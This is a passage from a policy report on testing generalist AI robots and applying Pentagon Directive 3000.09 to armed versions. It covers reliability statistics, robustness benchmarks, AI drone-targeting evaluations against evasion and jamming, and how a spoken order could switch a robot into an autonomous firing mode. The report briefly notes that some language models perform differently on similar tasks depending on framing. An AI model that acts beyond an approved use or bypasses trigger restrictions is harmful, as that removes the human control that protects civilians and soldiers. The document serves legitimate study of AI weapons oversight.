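*On the Need for a Statistical Foundation in Scenario-Based Testing* (Zhao, Aghazadeh-Chakherlou et al., 2025) gives a worked example with invented numbers. A car has 17 near misses in 500 real road scenarios (3.4%) and 45 in 2,000 simulated ones (2.25%). The assessors want to be 95% confident that the two rates lie within two percentage points of each other, but they reach only 83%. Doubling the simulated runs raises their confidence to 91%. After they improve the simulator, the car has 58 near misses in 2,000 runs (2.9%), which meets the 95% requirement. They then run 50,000 simulated scenarios and estimate that the near-miss rate is between 2.7%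 and 3.0%.

That final range is narrow only because it describes the simulator. The 500 road scenarios alone are compatible with a true rate from about 2% to 5%, and no number of simulated runs can narrow that range. Zhao and colleagues warn that a small real sample may mislead, and that when failures are very rare it will usually contain none. A simulator that never produces a failure would then appear to match the real sample perfectly.

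Simulation also doesn't remove the need for people to think of the situations a generalist robot might face. Programmers can simulate a tarpaulin only after somebody suggests that the robot might have to hold one. They then have to model accurately how wet canvas folds and slips, which is considerably harder than simulating two cars on a road.

### Searching for failures

Testers can use a limited number of trials to look for failures. *FATE-VLA* (2026) describes a tool that does this for four vision-language-action models that pick up objects in a simulator. Simple classifiers help the tool choose new scenes as testing proceeds. *Search-based Testing of Vision Language Models for In-Car Scene Understanding* (2026) reports that a similar search produced failure rates up to five times those of random testing for one model that describes scenes inside a car.

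The resulting failure rate is not the rate in ordinary use, as with the search for the convoy truck's worst case. Testers can correct for this with importance sampling, which weights each trial according to how common its conditions are in real use. Suppose half of a robot's 1,000 trials have the sun shining into its cameras, and it fails in 50 of those and in none of the others. The raw failure rate is 5%. If the sun shines into the cameras on only 1% of real deliveries, the weighted estimate is 0.1%, but that estimate is only as accurate as the 1% figure.

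Searching also doesn't guarantee that engineers will fix the faults that matter most. In a study of large IBM programs, about a third of the faults each caused a failure roughly once in 5,000 years of operation. Zhao calculates that removing 100 such faults would prevent 0.02 failures a year, while removing a single fault that causes a failure every five years would prevent 0.2. Zhao and colleagues show that searching by scenario works better than ordinary driving if a fault occurs in a rare situation, but worse if it occurs in a common one.

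This calculation changes in war because an enemy can make a rare situation common. An opponent who learns that the robot fails when the sun is low can attack at dawn from the east. Engineers therefore have good reason to fix some 5,000-year faults in a weapon, and a search that looks wasteful by civilian standards may be worth the money. But any search needs boundaries. *FATE-VLA*'s tool varies things like the object and its position within a small rectangle, and nobody can set boundaries that cover everything a soldier might ask for.

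### Weighting tasks by how often they occur

Reliability engineers use the term "operational profile" for a list of the demands on a system and how often each occurs. With such a list, testers can calculate an overall failure rate:

θ = w₁θ₁ + w₂θ₂ + … + wₙθₙ

Each θᵢ is the failure rate at one kind of task, and each *w*ᵢ is that task's share of the work. Weighting by share addresses a basic weakness of coverage figures. Zhao and colleagues observe that a team can reach 100% coverage by some criterion and still not know the remaining risk, because coverage counts the situations testers tried, regardless of how often they arise.

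The result depends heavily on how much weight each kind of task gets. Zhao cites an evaluation in which the language model GPT-4o scored 90.9% on one reading test and 55.2% on another. A user whose work is nine-tenths the first kind would get correct answers about 87% of the time, while a user with the opposite mix would get them about 59% of the time from the same model. Two battalions with the same type of robot could see an equally large difference in performance if their mixes of tasks differed as much.

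An army can use decades of records to estimate how heavily to weight each of a truck's tasks. For a generalist robot it would have to guess, and soldiers will change their habits as they discover what the robot does well. Weighting tasks by frequency can also leave rare but important ones untested. If moving casualties makes up 0.3% of orders, a random sample of 299 orders has a 41% chance of including none, in which case a robot that would drop every casualty could still get a clean record. Testers should therefore set a separate requirement for any task where failure could kill someone.

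### Counting evidence from before the test

Assessors know something about a robot before they test it, because engineers have reviewed the design, tested its parts and perhaps built similar machines. Bayesian statistics lets assessors express this knowledge as a prior, a set of probabilities for the failure rate, and update it with the test results.

Suppose assessors are 90% sure that the robot fails 0.1% of the time, and see a 10% chance that a serious flaw makes it fail 5% of the time. After 100 clean trials, they should be 99.9% sure of the 0.1% rate. Without those starting assumptions, the same trials would only rule out failure rates above about 3%. But the 0.1% figure came from the engineers, not from the trials. The trials made the 5% rate very unlikely, but could not have exposed an intermediate failure rate that the assessors never considered.

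*Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (2020) uses a more cautious method called conservative Bayesian inference. Assessors state only what they can justify, such as 90% confidence that the failure rate is below some figure. The method then bases its claim on the least favourable prior consistent with that statement. This yields useful claims from limited knowledge, but assessors still have to justify the 90% confidence.

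Confidence in a foundation model is difficult to justify. Littlewood and Strigini calculated that if a development method has succeeded *n* times out of *n*, someone with no other knowledge should expect the next product to succeed with probability (n + 1)/(n + 2). After ten good robots in a row, the eleventh would have about a 92% chance of success, provided it was built in much the same way. Engineers can gain further confidence in a conventional design by keeping it simple and changing little between versions, but neither practice applies to a large neural network that its developer frequently retrains on new data. Strigini's later work tries to account for changes in a system or its use, but he reports that strong claims remain hard to prove and that confidence after safe operation "depends heavily" on the confidence assessors had before it.

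Ashmore (2014), an analyst at Britain's Defence Science and Technology Laboratory, is more hopeful. In *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability*, he argues that engineers can quantify software reliability in at least one meaningful case, and that not doing so where possible may miss a chance to reduce risk. He accepts that it is unlikely to be practical every time. On that view, an army could reasonably demand a reliability figure for the resupply robot's water deliveries, even if nobody could produce one for "help the medic".

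### Measuring coverage in a learned representation

Listing factors by hand works badly for images, because nobody can write down every way in which two photographs of a track differ. *Input Distribution Coverage*, by Dola, Dwyer and Soffa, instead uses a variational autoencoder to find the factors. This is a neural network that compresses each input to a short list of numbers from which it can approximately rebuild the original. Testers treat those numbers as the factors and measure how much of their range the tests have covered. The method doesn't need a written specification of the inputs, which neural networks usually lack.

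A related measure is how many of the model's artificial neurons the tests activate. Wan and Wang cite research showing that tests with higher neuron coverage do not always find more faults, so they judge a set of tests by the failures it exposes.

Testers can use either method to discover that 300 test images are nearly identical before treating them as 300 independent trials. But an autoencoder learns its factors from example data. If all the examples come from Californian test ranges in summer, the tests could cover the whole learned space without including any snow. The compression may also discard the detail that causes a failure, such as a strip of tape on a crate. Testers would then count a crate with the tape and one without it as the same situation, even if the robot carried one and dropped the other.

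## How well do robot tests predict behaviour in conditions that were not tested?

A robot model's test score is a poor predictor of its behaviour in untested conditions. In results published in October 2026, one recent model completed 97% of a standard set of simulated tasks, but only 80% after changes to conditions such as the camera position, the lighting or the wording of the instruction. More varied training data reduces this drop, but there is weaker evidence that larger models help. Success under one kind of change is also a poor predictor of success under another.

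A distribution shift is a difference between the conditions in which a model was trained or tested and those in which it is used. The convoy truck's testers assumed that performance would change smoothly between the conditions they tried, which would let them infer performance in the rest of the envelope from 32 trips. Robotics researchers have tested how well foundation models perform in new conditions, but mostly with robot arms at tables, so their results apply more to the resupply robot's arms than to its wheels.

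### Moving the camera, the lights and the objects

Many researchers measure progress with LIBERO, a set of simulated tasks such as putting a bottle of salad dressing in a basket. In *LIBERO-Plus*, Fei, Wang and colleagues (2025) took ten models that completed between 77% and 98% of those tasks and changed one condition at a time. Moving the camera or starting the arm in a different pose lowered the average success rate by about 60 percentage points. Changing the lighting or the layout of the objects lowered it by about 30 points, and rewording the instruction lowered it by 25.

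Fei and colleagues call these changes modest, which is fair for some. They turned the camera by as little as 2 degrees, which a low branch could easily do to the resupply robot's mast. But they also moved it up to 75 degrees around the scene, or doubled its distance from the scene, and few engineers would expect a robot to cope with that unless its training had included such views.

The 2025 scores are already out of date. The table compares two of the models that received them with MCF-Proto, a newer model from *Beyond World-Frame Action Heads* (2026), on the 10,030 altered tasks that Fei and colleagues built.

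| What changed | π0, tested in 2025 | OpenVLA-OFT, tested in 2025 | MCF-Proto, May 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Camera position | 14% | 56% | 70% |
| Arm's starting pose | 6% | 32% | 66% |
| Wording of the instruction | 59% | 80% | 80% |
| Lighting | 85% | 89% | 98% |
| Background | 81% | 93% | 93% |
| Noise in the image | 79% | 76% | 84% |
| Layout of objects | 69% | 74% | 82% |

MCF-Proto describes the arm's movements relative to what the robot currently sees, not in fixed coordinates for the whole scene. This probably explains why it gained most when the camera or the starting pose changed. It handles changes in lighting almost perfectly but still fails about a third of the time when the arm starts in an unfamiliar pose.

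The 80% result comes from *RoboSeed* (2026), which tested the model ABot-M0 on all 10,030 altered tasks with no extra training. The model failed on 3% of the standard tasks and 20% of the altered ones, a sixfold increase. An official relying only on the standard result would have expected about 330 failures in 10,030 runs, but there were 2,003.

Part of a model's resistance to changed conditions can come from the robot's hardware. Several of the 2025 models coped well with new lighting, and Fei and colleagues found out why by blacking out cameras. Success fell almost to zero when every camera was black, but three models with a second camera on the robot's wrist still completed 43–67% of their tasks when only the main camera was black. The wrist camera is so close to the object that changes in the room's lighting hardly affect its view. If mud covered that camera on the resupply robot, a good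 lighting score from the test range would no longer apply.

Changes in conditions also lower a robot's success rate more in combination than their separate effects suggest. Suppose a model keeps 80% of its usual successes when the camera is shifted and 60% when the image is blurred. If the two effects were independent, it would keep 48% with both changes. Fei and colleagues tested pairs of changes on OpenVLA-OFT, with 2,000 runs per condition, and the model consistently did worse than this calculation predicts. Testers who examine each condition separately will therefore tend to overestimate how well such a robot works in bad weather on a bad track. To correct this, they have to test the combinations, as the convoy truck's testers did for rain and darkness.

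### Robots that ignored their instructions

The 2025 models seemed to handle reworded instructions fairly well, but some of them were barely using the instructions. When Fei and colleagues deleted the instruction, OpenVLA-OFT did about as well as before on one group of tasks, in which the robot picks up a particular object. They then asked for a different object in the same scene, such as tomato sauce instead of alphabet soup. The success rate fell almost to zero, and the arm tended to reach for the soup.

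*LIBERO-PRO* (Zhou, Xu and colleagues, 2025) found that three models, OpenVLA, π0 and π0.5, tended to repeat trained movements even when the instruction or scene had changed. A model given a meaningless string of letters as its instruction still put the salad dressing in the basket. When the researchers removed the bottle, the arm reached for the place where the bottle normally stood and closed its gripper on nothing. A model that could put a bowl on a stove and turn the stove on as separate tasks consistently failed when one instruction asked for both.

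The cause is partly that LIBERO's test tasks are the same as its training tasks, apart from tiny shifts in where the objects start. If the task in a scene with a bottle and a basket is always to put the bottle in the basket, a model can succeed by recognising the scene and repeating a movement. Zhou and colleagues moved the objects further, and the success rates of OpenVLA and π0 collapsed once the displacement passed 0.2 of the simulator's distance units. π0.5, which had more varied training data, still succeeded sometimes at displacements up to about 0.4.

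The same mistake could easily happen at a depot. If every test of the resupply robot at the water point asks for water cans, a robot that ignores its orders and always fetches water will pass them all. A tester can catch this with little extra work by keeping the scene the same and changing the order, such as by asking for the fuel can beside the water.

Newer models that score well on reworded instructions still need to be tested on new ones. ABot-M0 succeeded on 84% of LIBERO-Plus's rewordings, but *RoboSeed* notes that the comparison does not show that the model understands all language variations. The four models tested in Darwish and colleagues' simulated kitchen in 2026 also did well on rewordings but failed every new instruction.

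### More data and larger models

Fei and colleagues tried to fix this weakness by training OpenVLA-OFT on more than 20,000 recordings with varied scenes. Its overall success rate on the altered tasks rose from 68% to 80%. With a moved camera it rose from 56% to 93%, but with a new starting pose it rose only from 22% to 30%. The gains are real, but the researchers made the training scenes with the same kind of software as the test scenes, so they largely turned untested conditions into familiar ones. This is probably worth the money, but it works only for conditions that somebody has thought of.

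Researchers at the Toyota Research Institute asked whether training a robot on many tasks makes it better at coping with change in any one of them. *A Careful Examination of Large Behavior Models for Multitask Dexterous Manipulation* (TRI LBM Team, 2025) describes models trained on about 1,700 hours of demonstrations, including demonstrations of more than 500 of the institute's own tasks. The team trained these models further on a single task and compared them with models trained only on that task.

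The team took unusual care to make the comparison fair. The operator running each real trial did not know which model controlled the robot. The models were tested in random order from the same starting layout, which the operator reproduced by moving the objects until the live camera picture matched a stored one. The team ran 1,800 real trials, 50 for each combination of task, model and condition, and usually ran 200 simulated trials for each combination.

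Broad training helped most when conditions changed. The broadly trained models clearly outperformed the specialists on three of 16 simulated tasks in ordinary conditions and on ten in altered conditions. Success still fell on most tasks when conditions changed. The TRI team chose tasks hard enough to produce success rates of around 50%, so the study is good evidence about which training method works better, but it doesn't show how reliable a finished product would be.

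When a broadly trained model had to turn a cup upside down in the simulator, the arm never left its starting position in 89 of 200 runs under ordinary conditions. This fault did not appear in the altered conditions, which suggests that ordinary conditions are not always easier. The study's error margins also apply only to particular trained copies of each model and leave out chance variation between training runs. If a developer retrains a robot every month, that variation could affect its behaviour as much as the weather does.

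*A Taxonomy for Evaluating Generalist Robot Manipulation Policies* (Gao, Belkhale and colleagues, 2025) compared two versions of OpenVLA, one trained on a single robot dataset and the other on a much larger mixture from many kinds of robot. Training on the larger mixture raised success from 22% to 48% on tests that changed both what the robot sees and how it must move, such as a higher table or a fatter carrot. But it brought no significant improvement on the changes that the first version had handled worst, which included new camera positions and objects of a different shape.

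They also compared two robot models that differed mainly in the size of the language model inside them, 7 billion parameters versus 0.5 billion. With altered instructions, the model with the larger one succeeded 35% of the time and the other 18%, a difference that could be due to chance (p = 0.104). Size may help, but a language model 14 times larger did not come close to solving the problem.

In a second set of trials with two-armed robots, Google DeepMind's Gemini Robotics On-Device consistently beat two other models. It could follow an instruction translated into a new language, which the others almost entirely failed to do. Gao and colleagues suspect that its stronger vision-language model partly explains this, along with other design improvements.

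An upgrade can also help on some tasks and hurt on others. *Vision-Language-Action or World-Action?* (2026) reports tests of a new design, JAM, on two underlying models, with the old and new versions run on the same 1,506 altered tasks. For the first model, 71 tasks with a moved camera succeeded only with JAM and nine succeeded only without it. For the second, the figures were 31 and 28, so JAM made almost no difference to the total. Some of these changes are luck, because each task was run only once. But an army that installed the second upgrade might have lost nearly as many abilities as it gained while seeing almost no change in the average score.

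### From one set of tasks to another

Officials would need far fewer tests if a robot that did well at one thing could be trusted to do well at others. Gao and colleagues provide the most direct evidence on this. They sorted the changes a robot might meet into 22 kinds, according to whether each alters what the robot sees, what it is told or how it must move. Their first set of trials used four basic tasks, such as putting a carrot on a plate, and 55 variations covering 13 of the 22 kinds. They ran three models five times in every condition, for 885 real trials.

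They then calculated whether the models that did well under one kind of change also did well under another. A correlation of 1 would mean that one score predicts the other perfectly, and 0 that it doesn't help predict it. The average correlation was 0.84 between different kinds of purely visual change, but 0.02 between changes from different categories. Even scores on different changes to the instruction did not predict each other (−0.07), so a model that understood synonyms was no more likely to understand "the orange object".

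On this evidence, a robot's performance with dust on its lens may help testers predict its performance in fog, but will not help them predict how it handles an oddly phrased order. The figures are rough because they come from a small number of models and only five runs per condition. A robot that succeeds in all five runs could still have a true failure rate of 45%. More trials might reveal a moderate correlation that this study missed.

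Fixed lists of tasks may not even show which of several robots is best. *RoboArena* (Atreya, Pertsch and colleagues, 2025) let evaluators at seven universities choose their own tasks and places, though all used the same type of robot arm. For each task, a server picked two of seven models at random, and the evaluator ran both without knowing which was which, then recorded a preference. Evaluators made 612 such comparisons. To provide a full ranking to check against, they also ran the other five models on every task, for 4,284 runs in total.

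A conventional test with 17 fixed tasks and 44 runs per model did not reliably reproduce that ranking, whereas about 100 of the freely chosen comparisons were enough to come close to it. The new method had a slight advantage, because the full ranking came from the same freely chosen tasks. Even so, the result shows that the models' ranking on 17 standard tasks did not carry over to the hundreds of tasks that people chose themselves.

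Military testers could copy this method by letting soldiers set the tasks. The testers would quickly learn about orders they had not thought of, and developers would find it hard to tune a model to the test. But a ranking only shows which robot to prefer. The best of seven models might still drop one casualty in five. The Army's planned head-to-head comparison of off-road driving software will have the same limitation unless it also includes a pass mark.

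Large general-purpose models also score very differently on tests that look alike to a person. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) reports that the five best models correctly answered 96–98% of a set of easy questions, many of them about pictures. In *An Exam for Active Observers* (2026), the best model solved nine of 85 visual puzzles (10.6%), while three people averaged 96%. The puzzles involve scanning an image piece by piece, for instance to count its separate regions. The two exams may not have included the same models, but that alone is unlikely to explain so large a gap. An official who knew only the first result could easily conclude that these models see about as well as people do.

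*Evaluating Multimodal LLMs as Generalist Vision-Language-Action Agents for Drone Control* finds that small open models navigate drones well but often fail to follow the required procedure or to end the task properly. A test of navigation alone would miss these failures, such as a drone that reaches the right place but does not stop.

### From the simulator to a real machine

Simulation makes it practical to test thousands of conditions, so it matters whether a simulated score predicts a real one. Atreya and colleagues observe that even simulators built for realism often support few kinds of task and sometimes fail to reflect real performance.

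The Toyota Research Institute's team ran some tasks both in simulation and on real robots. In two of them the real robot succeeded more often, although the team had expected the simulated versions to be easier because a simulator has less uncertainty. In one, turning a mug the right way up, the simulator ended each run at a fixed time, while human operators let the real robot finish. When the team applied the same time limit to the real runs, the real success rate fell to about the simulated level. They found no such explanation for the other task, putting a kiwi fruit in the centre of a table. They also could not directly compare simulated and real results under altered conditions, which matter most to a certifying official, because they had altered the conditions differently in simulation and on the real robots.

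Graders of real trials also make mistakes. Other members of the Toyota project rechecked about 27% of nearly 2,700 real runs and disagreed with the original graders about success in 2.3% of them. That disagreement rate hardly affects a comparison between robots that succeed half the time, but it is larger than the 1% failure rate an army might want to prove. The army would therefore have to grade its trials more accurately than a careful research laboratory did.

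In 2026 Anthropic and its partner Andon Labs tested whether general AI models, the kind that people use for writing and programming, could operate a drone. The work, called Project Pilot, led to a benchmark named Drone-Bench. The drone had to find a particular person in an office and follow them. Andon Labs divided the job into five parts:

- building a map from videos of the office;
- working out where the drone is on the map;
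- flying between rooms;
- spotting the person from a photograph;
- following them.

The models wrote control software for the drone instead of steering it directly. In *Should we be worried about how good AI is getting at coding*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, Andon Labs explains that steering step by step made the drone too slow to follow anyone and that models were "really bad at this". Writing software helps testers because they can examine the finished software before take-off and it stays the same from flight to flight. They lose this advantage if the model writes new software for every mission.

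Andon Labs tested 15 models from three developers. To pass a part, a model had to match software that the company's staff had written with the help of AI coding tools. The best model, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, passed four parts in simulation but reached only about 47% of the required standard at building the map. On the real drone, it was better than the staff's software at spotting and following the person, but it could not get from one room to another and once flew at a wall it had mistaken for a doorway.

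The simulated tests had correctly identified the weak part, but they were less useful for predicting how its errors would affect the other parts. Errors in the map threw off the drone's estimate of its position and then its route, although the model had passed Andon Labs' separate tests of both. Testing one component at a time, as the Pentagon's guidebook recommends, is good for finding faults but can't replace a test of the whole machine. Anthropic also lists limits of the experiment: the drone flew slowly, in one office with few people, and never outdoors in a crowd.

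### Succeeding once and succeeding every time

Drone-Bench results also depend on whether testers score a model by its best run or its average run. Andon Labs ran each part ten times. Claude Fable 5 met the standard on four parts when scored by its best run, but on only three when scored by its average. Across all the models, average performance trailed best performance by about six months of progress. A developer's video of a drone's best flight might therefore show what customers can expect from ordinary flights six months later.

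Kelly and colleagues measured the same gap in 18 general-purpose models, using 544 questions that people find easy, grouped into families of four closely related versions. The five best models answered 96–98% correctly on a single try, but averaged 86% when they had to be right consistently across repeated tries and related versions.

Much of that fall comes from multiplying probabilities. If a model has a 97% chance of getting each of four questions right, and its errors are independent, it will get all four right about 89% of the time. Under the same assumption, if the resupply robot succeeded at 97% of its deliveries, it would have only a 54% chance of completing 20 in a row. Kelly and colleagues chose questions that at least one model had already got wrong, so their figures do not measure how often models fail at easy questions in general.

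Errors in visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers, and giving models more time to reason helped much less with pictures than with text. A robot that mistakes a wall for a doorway therefore may not correct itself by reasoning for longer. It might do better to move and look again, which a model answering a question about a single photograph cannot do.

Language models give inconsistent results even on written questions with clear answers. *Revealing what benchmark scores hide* (2026) tested 21 of them on several versions of the same problems. The typical model failed at least one rewording of 18% of the school mathematics problems it had solved in the original wording. That share ranged from 8% for the most consistent model to 82% for the least consistent. The typical model also solved at least one other version of 64% of the problems it had originally failed. A single trial,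 whether it succeeds or fails, is therefore weak evidence of whether a robot can do a task.

The rewordings in these experiments were not malicious, but people can change a robot's behaviour by deliberately manipulating the scene or the instruction. Some language models also perform differently on similar tasks depending on their framing.

### Weapons, rough ground and opponents

Few public studies involve weapons, rough terrain or an active opponent, so evidence is scarcest for the conditions armed forces most need to know about. The robot arms in these experiments worked at tables without anyone trying to make them fail.

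Anthropic's *Measuring tactical intelligence targeting and conventional weapons capabilities of AI models* (2026) describes tests of whether general AI models could write software to guide a simulated drone into a vehicle. The best model at this task, Claude Opus 5, hit a parked, brightly coloured vehicle on 80% of its launches. Its success rate fell to 47% when the vehicle drove at a steady speed, and to 30% when the vehicle varied its speed among roadside obstacles. Its success rate was 8% against a vehicle in a dull colour. None of the models succeeded consistently when the vehicle was camouflaged, dodged the drone or stood among decoys.

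A tester who tried only the parked vehicle would have reported a rate of 80%, but an enemy could have brought it close to zero with some paint and a few decoys. The average across all nine settings was 20%, which itself depends on how many easy settings the designers included.

The same study found that most models could fly a simulated route with genuine satellite signals, but almost none ended within five metres of the destination when the signals were jammed or falsified. All the models did poorly when false signals drifted slowly. None succeeded on the hardest route, a long one on which the signals jumped abruptly and then drifted steadily near the end.

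These results do not transfer directly to a fielded weapon. Anthropic notes that its simulated pictures were much simpler than reality, which made some settings easier, and that hiding a vehicle is easier in the simulator than outdoors. Some real drones also have better cameras and dedicated tracking equipment. The models had only 12 launches to improve their software, with no human help. The vehicle followed a programmed pattern of evasion, whereas a human crew could change tactics after watching three drones miss. The Directive requires tests against opponents who adapt.

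## How would a generalist robot fare in a 3000.09 review?

An armed generalist robot could probably pass a Directive 3000.09 review for one narrow use, such as guarding a marked stretch of road by day. The 2023 text offers officials much less guidance on the robot's other possible uses. Some of the directive's rules suit a weapon with a few fixed modes and stable software, but a soldier can change this robot's job by talking to it.

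### Four versions of the resupply robot

| What the army lets the robot do | Category | Directive's testing rules | Senior review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carry supplies, with no weapon | Outside the Directive | Do not apply | No |
| Fire at a person whom a soldier has picked on a screen | Semi-autonomous | Apply | No |
| Shoot down drones that attack the robot, while a soldier can stop it | Operator-supervised autonomous | Apply | No |
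| Pick out and shoot armed people on a road | Autonomous | Apply | Before formal development and again before fielding |

The Department of Defense excludes "unarmed platforms" from the Directive without defining the term. An unarmed robot that drops a casualty could kill him, but the Directive would not apply, so the army's ordinary testing has to catch the fault. The meaning of "unarmed" is obvious for a truck but less clear for a robot with hands. A robot that can pick up a water can might also pick up a grenade and throw it through a window when a soldier asks. Officials would have to decide whether the robot became a weapon when somebody trained it to throw, when the soldier handed it the grenade, or not at all.

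Once the army mounts the machine gun on the robot, the robot is a weapon system. If a soldier taps a figure on a screen before each burst, the system is semi-autonomous, even though the model tracks the figure, aims the gun and times the shot. The testing rules and the legal review apply, but the senior officials do not have to approve the system.

Read literally, the exemptions allow a robot that chooses its own targets to defend itself, but not the soldiers beside it, without senior review. One exemption covers supervised weapons that protect uncrewed vehicles, so the army can let the robot shoot down drones in its own defence. The exemption for protecting people covers only occupied bases and crewed vehicles, ships and aircraft, which leaves out a platoon walking through a wood.

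No exemption covers a weapon that selects people and shoots them, so the road-guarding robot needs both reviews.

### When an order changes the category

A conventional weapon changes mode when someone flips a switch or loads new software, but a spoken instruction might be enough to change the resupply robot's mode, for example if a sergeant who has been tapping targets on the screen says "just shoot anyone who comes round that bend."

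A robot that would obey the sergeant fits the Directive's definitions of both autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons. An autonomous weapon "can select and engage targets" without further intervention by an operator, while a semi-autonomous weapon "is intended to only engage" targets that an operator has selected. The Directive exempts semi-autonomous weapons from senior review if they have no mode in which they are *intended* to work autonomously. The army could therefore try to avoid the review by writing in the manual that soldiers must pick every target.

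Tan reports that some weapons able to operate autonomously are semi-autonomous "by doctrine and policy alone". Anduril's Altius drones, for example, can reportedly carry out a whole mission on their own, but the company's chief executive said in 2023 that an operator still decides whether to attack. This arrangement is reasonable if the army can lock the autonomous mode, but weak if ordinary speech unlocks it. A separate program that released the trigger only for a figure the soldier had just tapped would enforce the restriction, and testers could check that program by itself.

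Commanders must also use each weapon in line with its testing, training and approval. The sergeant's order would probably breach those limits whatever the robot did next. But a sergeant under fire can't easily tell which orders the approval covers. "Watch that road while we move" might mean "report what you see" or "shoot what you see". Because the Directive requires an interface that clearly indicates which actions the system will perform, the robot should at least state its interpretation before acting. Testers could give it 100 ambiguous orders and count how often it does so.

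### The 2026 debate over definitions

In June and July 2026, analysts and members of Congress proposed several changes to the rules, some of which would put the resupply robot in a different category.

Tan would keep the existing categories and clarify their boundaries. In one of Tan's examples, a brigade sends a drone swarm against a particular formation of tanks, which scatters before the drones arrive. An officer selected the formation, but it is unclear whether the drones may now hunt for single tanks that supposedly belonged to it. The robot could face the same problem within seconds. If a soldier taps three men beside a wall and they run into a crowd, the model has to decide which people in the crowd she picked.

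Kateryna Bondar and Matt Mande of CSIS want a broader definition that covers any agent "capable of selecting and engaging targets" without further human intervention, including software that commands other weapons. Because this definition depends on capability, the resupply robot would probably count as autonomous from the day it got its gun, regardless of what was written in the manual. That would close the loophole, but it would also send many more armed robots to the senior officials for review. Bondar and Mande go further and would include any agent whose actions "can lead to a kill or to destruction". Read literally, that covers an unarmed robot bringing ammunition to a mortar crew, which seems too broad to be useful. They urge the Pentagon to start experimenting with autonomy now and are not trying to slow it down.

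The House committee's text would extend the rules to AI "intended to support, recommend, or materially influence" decisions about force, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine. Bryan Clark argues for caution there because a human planning staff contains many specialists who check one another, while nobody can easily trace how a model reached its plan. The committee's change might cover an unarmed robot that tells a platoon which of two trucks is hostile, but the word "intended" again makes this uncertain, because the army bought that robot to carry water.

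A bipartisan bill would regulate strikes rather than categories of weapons. It would bar intentionally lethal strikes by autonomous or AI-enabled weapons without "meaningful human oversight" or a human decision-maker in the loop, according to the Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs in *Beyer, Barrett, Jacobs Introduce Bipartisan Legislation Requiring Human Control Over Autonomous Weapons* (2026). This would avoid arguments about modes, but officials would still have to decide whether a soldier glancing at a video feed provides meaningful oversight.

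### What reviewers could check with confidence

Suppose the army applies for approval to use the robot to guard a road. The robot would be allowed to shoot people carrying rifles or rocket launchers, but only by day, for up to two hours, and inside a sector that an officer draws on a map. The officer would first have to check that civilians have left the sector.

The rules on time and area suit this robot well, because testers can check them without understanding the model. A simple program can cut power to the trigger after two hours or whenever the gun points outside the sector. If jamming makes the robot's position uncertain, the robot must stop or get further operator input. Gallego counts geographic limits and the ability to stop a weapon among the Directive's existing safeguards. The army would have to draw the sector around where the bullets can land, which may be kilometres past the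 target. Even a perfect boundary would not protect a farmer who walks into the sector.

The Directive also requires monitoring after fielding, which suits a robot that takes orders in words. The robot can record every order, and an analyst can compare those orders with the ones used in testing. If 8% of the first month's orders resemble nothing the testers tried, the army learns how far its troops have gone beyond the approved uses, but only after the robot has acted on those orders.

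The Directive ties the standard of testing to the consequences of an unintended engagement, so officials can demand much stronger evidence for shooting people than for shooting down drones. That makes sense if they can keep the two uses separate. But if one model handles both and soldiers can order either, officials should set the standard by the most harmful order the robot would carry out, even if soldiers rarely give it.

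### Operating states that nobody can list

The retesting rules, with their operating states and state transition matrix, are much harder to apply. Engineers could list five outer modes for the armed robot, such as Safe, Drive, Watch, Track and Fire, and testers could use the resulting 25-cell matrix to check that it never goes straight from Drive to Fire. But retraining might change what triggers a transition without changing any cell. The old version might go from Watch to Track when it sees a man with a rifle, and the new version when it sees a man with a crutch. A tester who looked only at the matrix would miss this change, because the matrix allows that transition in both versions.

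Engineers could instead take the definition literally. The Department of Defense defines an operating state as "a variable or vector reflecting the status of the system", and the numbers inside a neural network form a vector. A network with just 1,000 internal values, each either on or off, would have 2¹⁰⁰⁰ possible states, or about 10³⁰¹. Large models have far more values, most of which can take many settings, so nobody could write out such a matrix.

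Other provisions besides the matrix can also trigger retesting. The Congressional Research Service reads the Directive as requiring new tests when machine learning changes a system's operating state. Another clause requires "any further changes" after initial operational testing to undergo appropriate tests, as the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation directs. The stated purpose is to ensure that "critical safety features have not been degraded". A stop button is plainly a safety feature. The ability to tell a crutch from a rifle should also count as one, but that decision would fall to the director, whose office would lose two-thirds of its funding under the Pentagon's budget request, according to Liang.

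If passed, the *Responsible Artificial Intelligence Defense Act of 2026* (Coons and Reed, 2026) would write the operating states and the matrix into law. Pentagon officials could then add better tests for neural networks, but they could not drop the old scheme on their own.

### Well-defined uses and quick fixes

The road-guarding application comes close to the "explicit, well-defined uses" that the Pentagon's reliability principle calls for. An application for "perimeter security" would be too broad, because the term might cover searching a visitor, chasing an intruder or firing at a car that fails to stop.

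Even if a robot's uses are well defined, testing may miss the worst surprises, because the principle calls for testing *within* those uses and the surprises may come from orders outside them. The Directive partly addresses this by making officials responsible for turning the ethical principles into "concrete, testable requirements". One such requirement might be that the robot refuses, or refers to an officer, at least 99 of every 100 orders to shoot that fall outside its approved use, which would give testers a reason to try those orders.

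The rule on reprogramming assumes that engineers can correct one behaviour without disturbing others. Suppose the robot mistakes 4% of men carrying shovels for riflemen, and engineers retrain the model overnight on new pictures of shovels, cutting the error rate to below 1%. They have shown that they can correct unintended behaviour quickly, but the retraining may have made the same network worse at recognising crutches, tripods and fishing rods. Machine-learning engineers call a severe loss of old abilities after new training "catastrophic forgetting".

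When researchers upgraded one robot model to the JAM design, it began to fail almost as many moved-camera tasks as it began to pass. This is only indirect evidence about correcting a fault, because the upgrade was not a repair.

Testers can reduce the danger by running the new version through all the old tests, but at ten minutes per field encounter, 299 trials take about 50 hours and cover only one kind of encounter. An army that retrains the model overnight would be tempted to send the robot back to the field before testers had finished. The army may do better to withdraw the road-guarding order for a week without changing the model.

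### Does the changed robot need a new approval?

Suppose the developer supplies new weights (the numbers that training adjusts) after the senior officials have approved the road-guarding robot. Under the "substantially differ" rule, the army needs two new reviews if changes to the algorithms or intended use take the robot "outside the scope of what was previously approved".

The Directive does not define "algorithm", so engineers could disagree about whether new weights change it. The code stays the same, but the weights determine whom the robot shoots. The scope that officials write into the first approval therefore matters more, because it determines how often they will have to review the robot again. If they approved version 4.2 of the model, any new weights fall outside the approval. If they approved a robot that mistakes no more than one unarmed person in 1,000 for an armed one, an update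 could stay within it for as long as tests show that the robot meets this limit.

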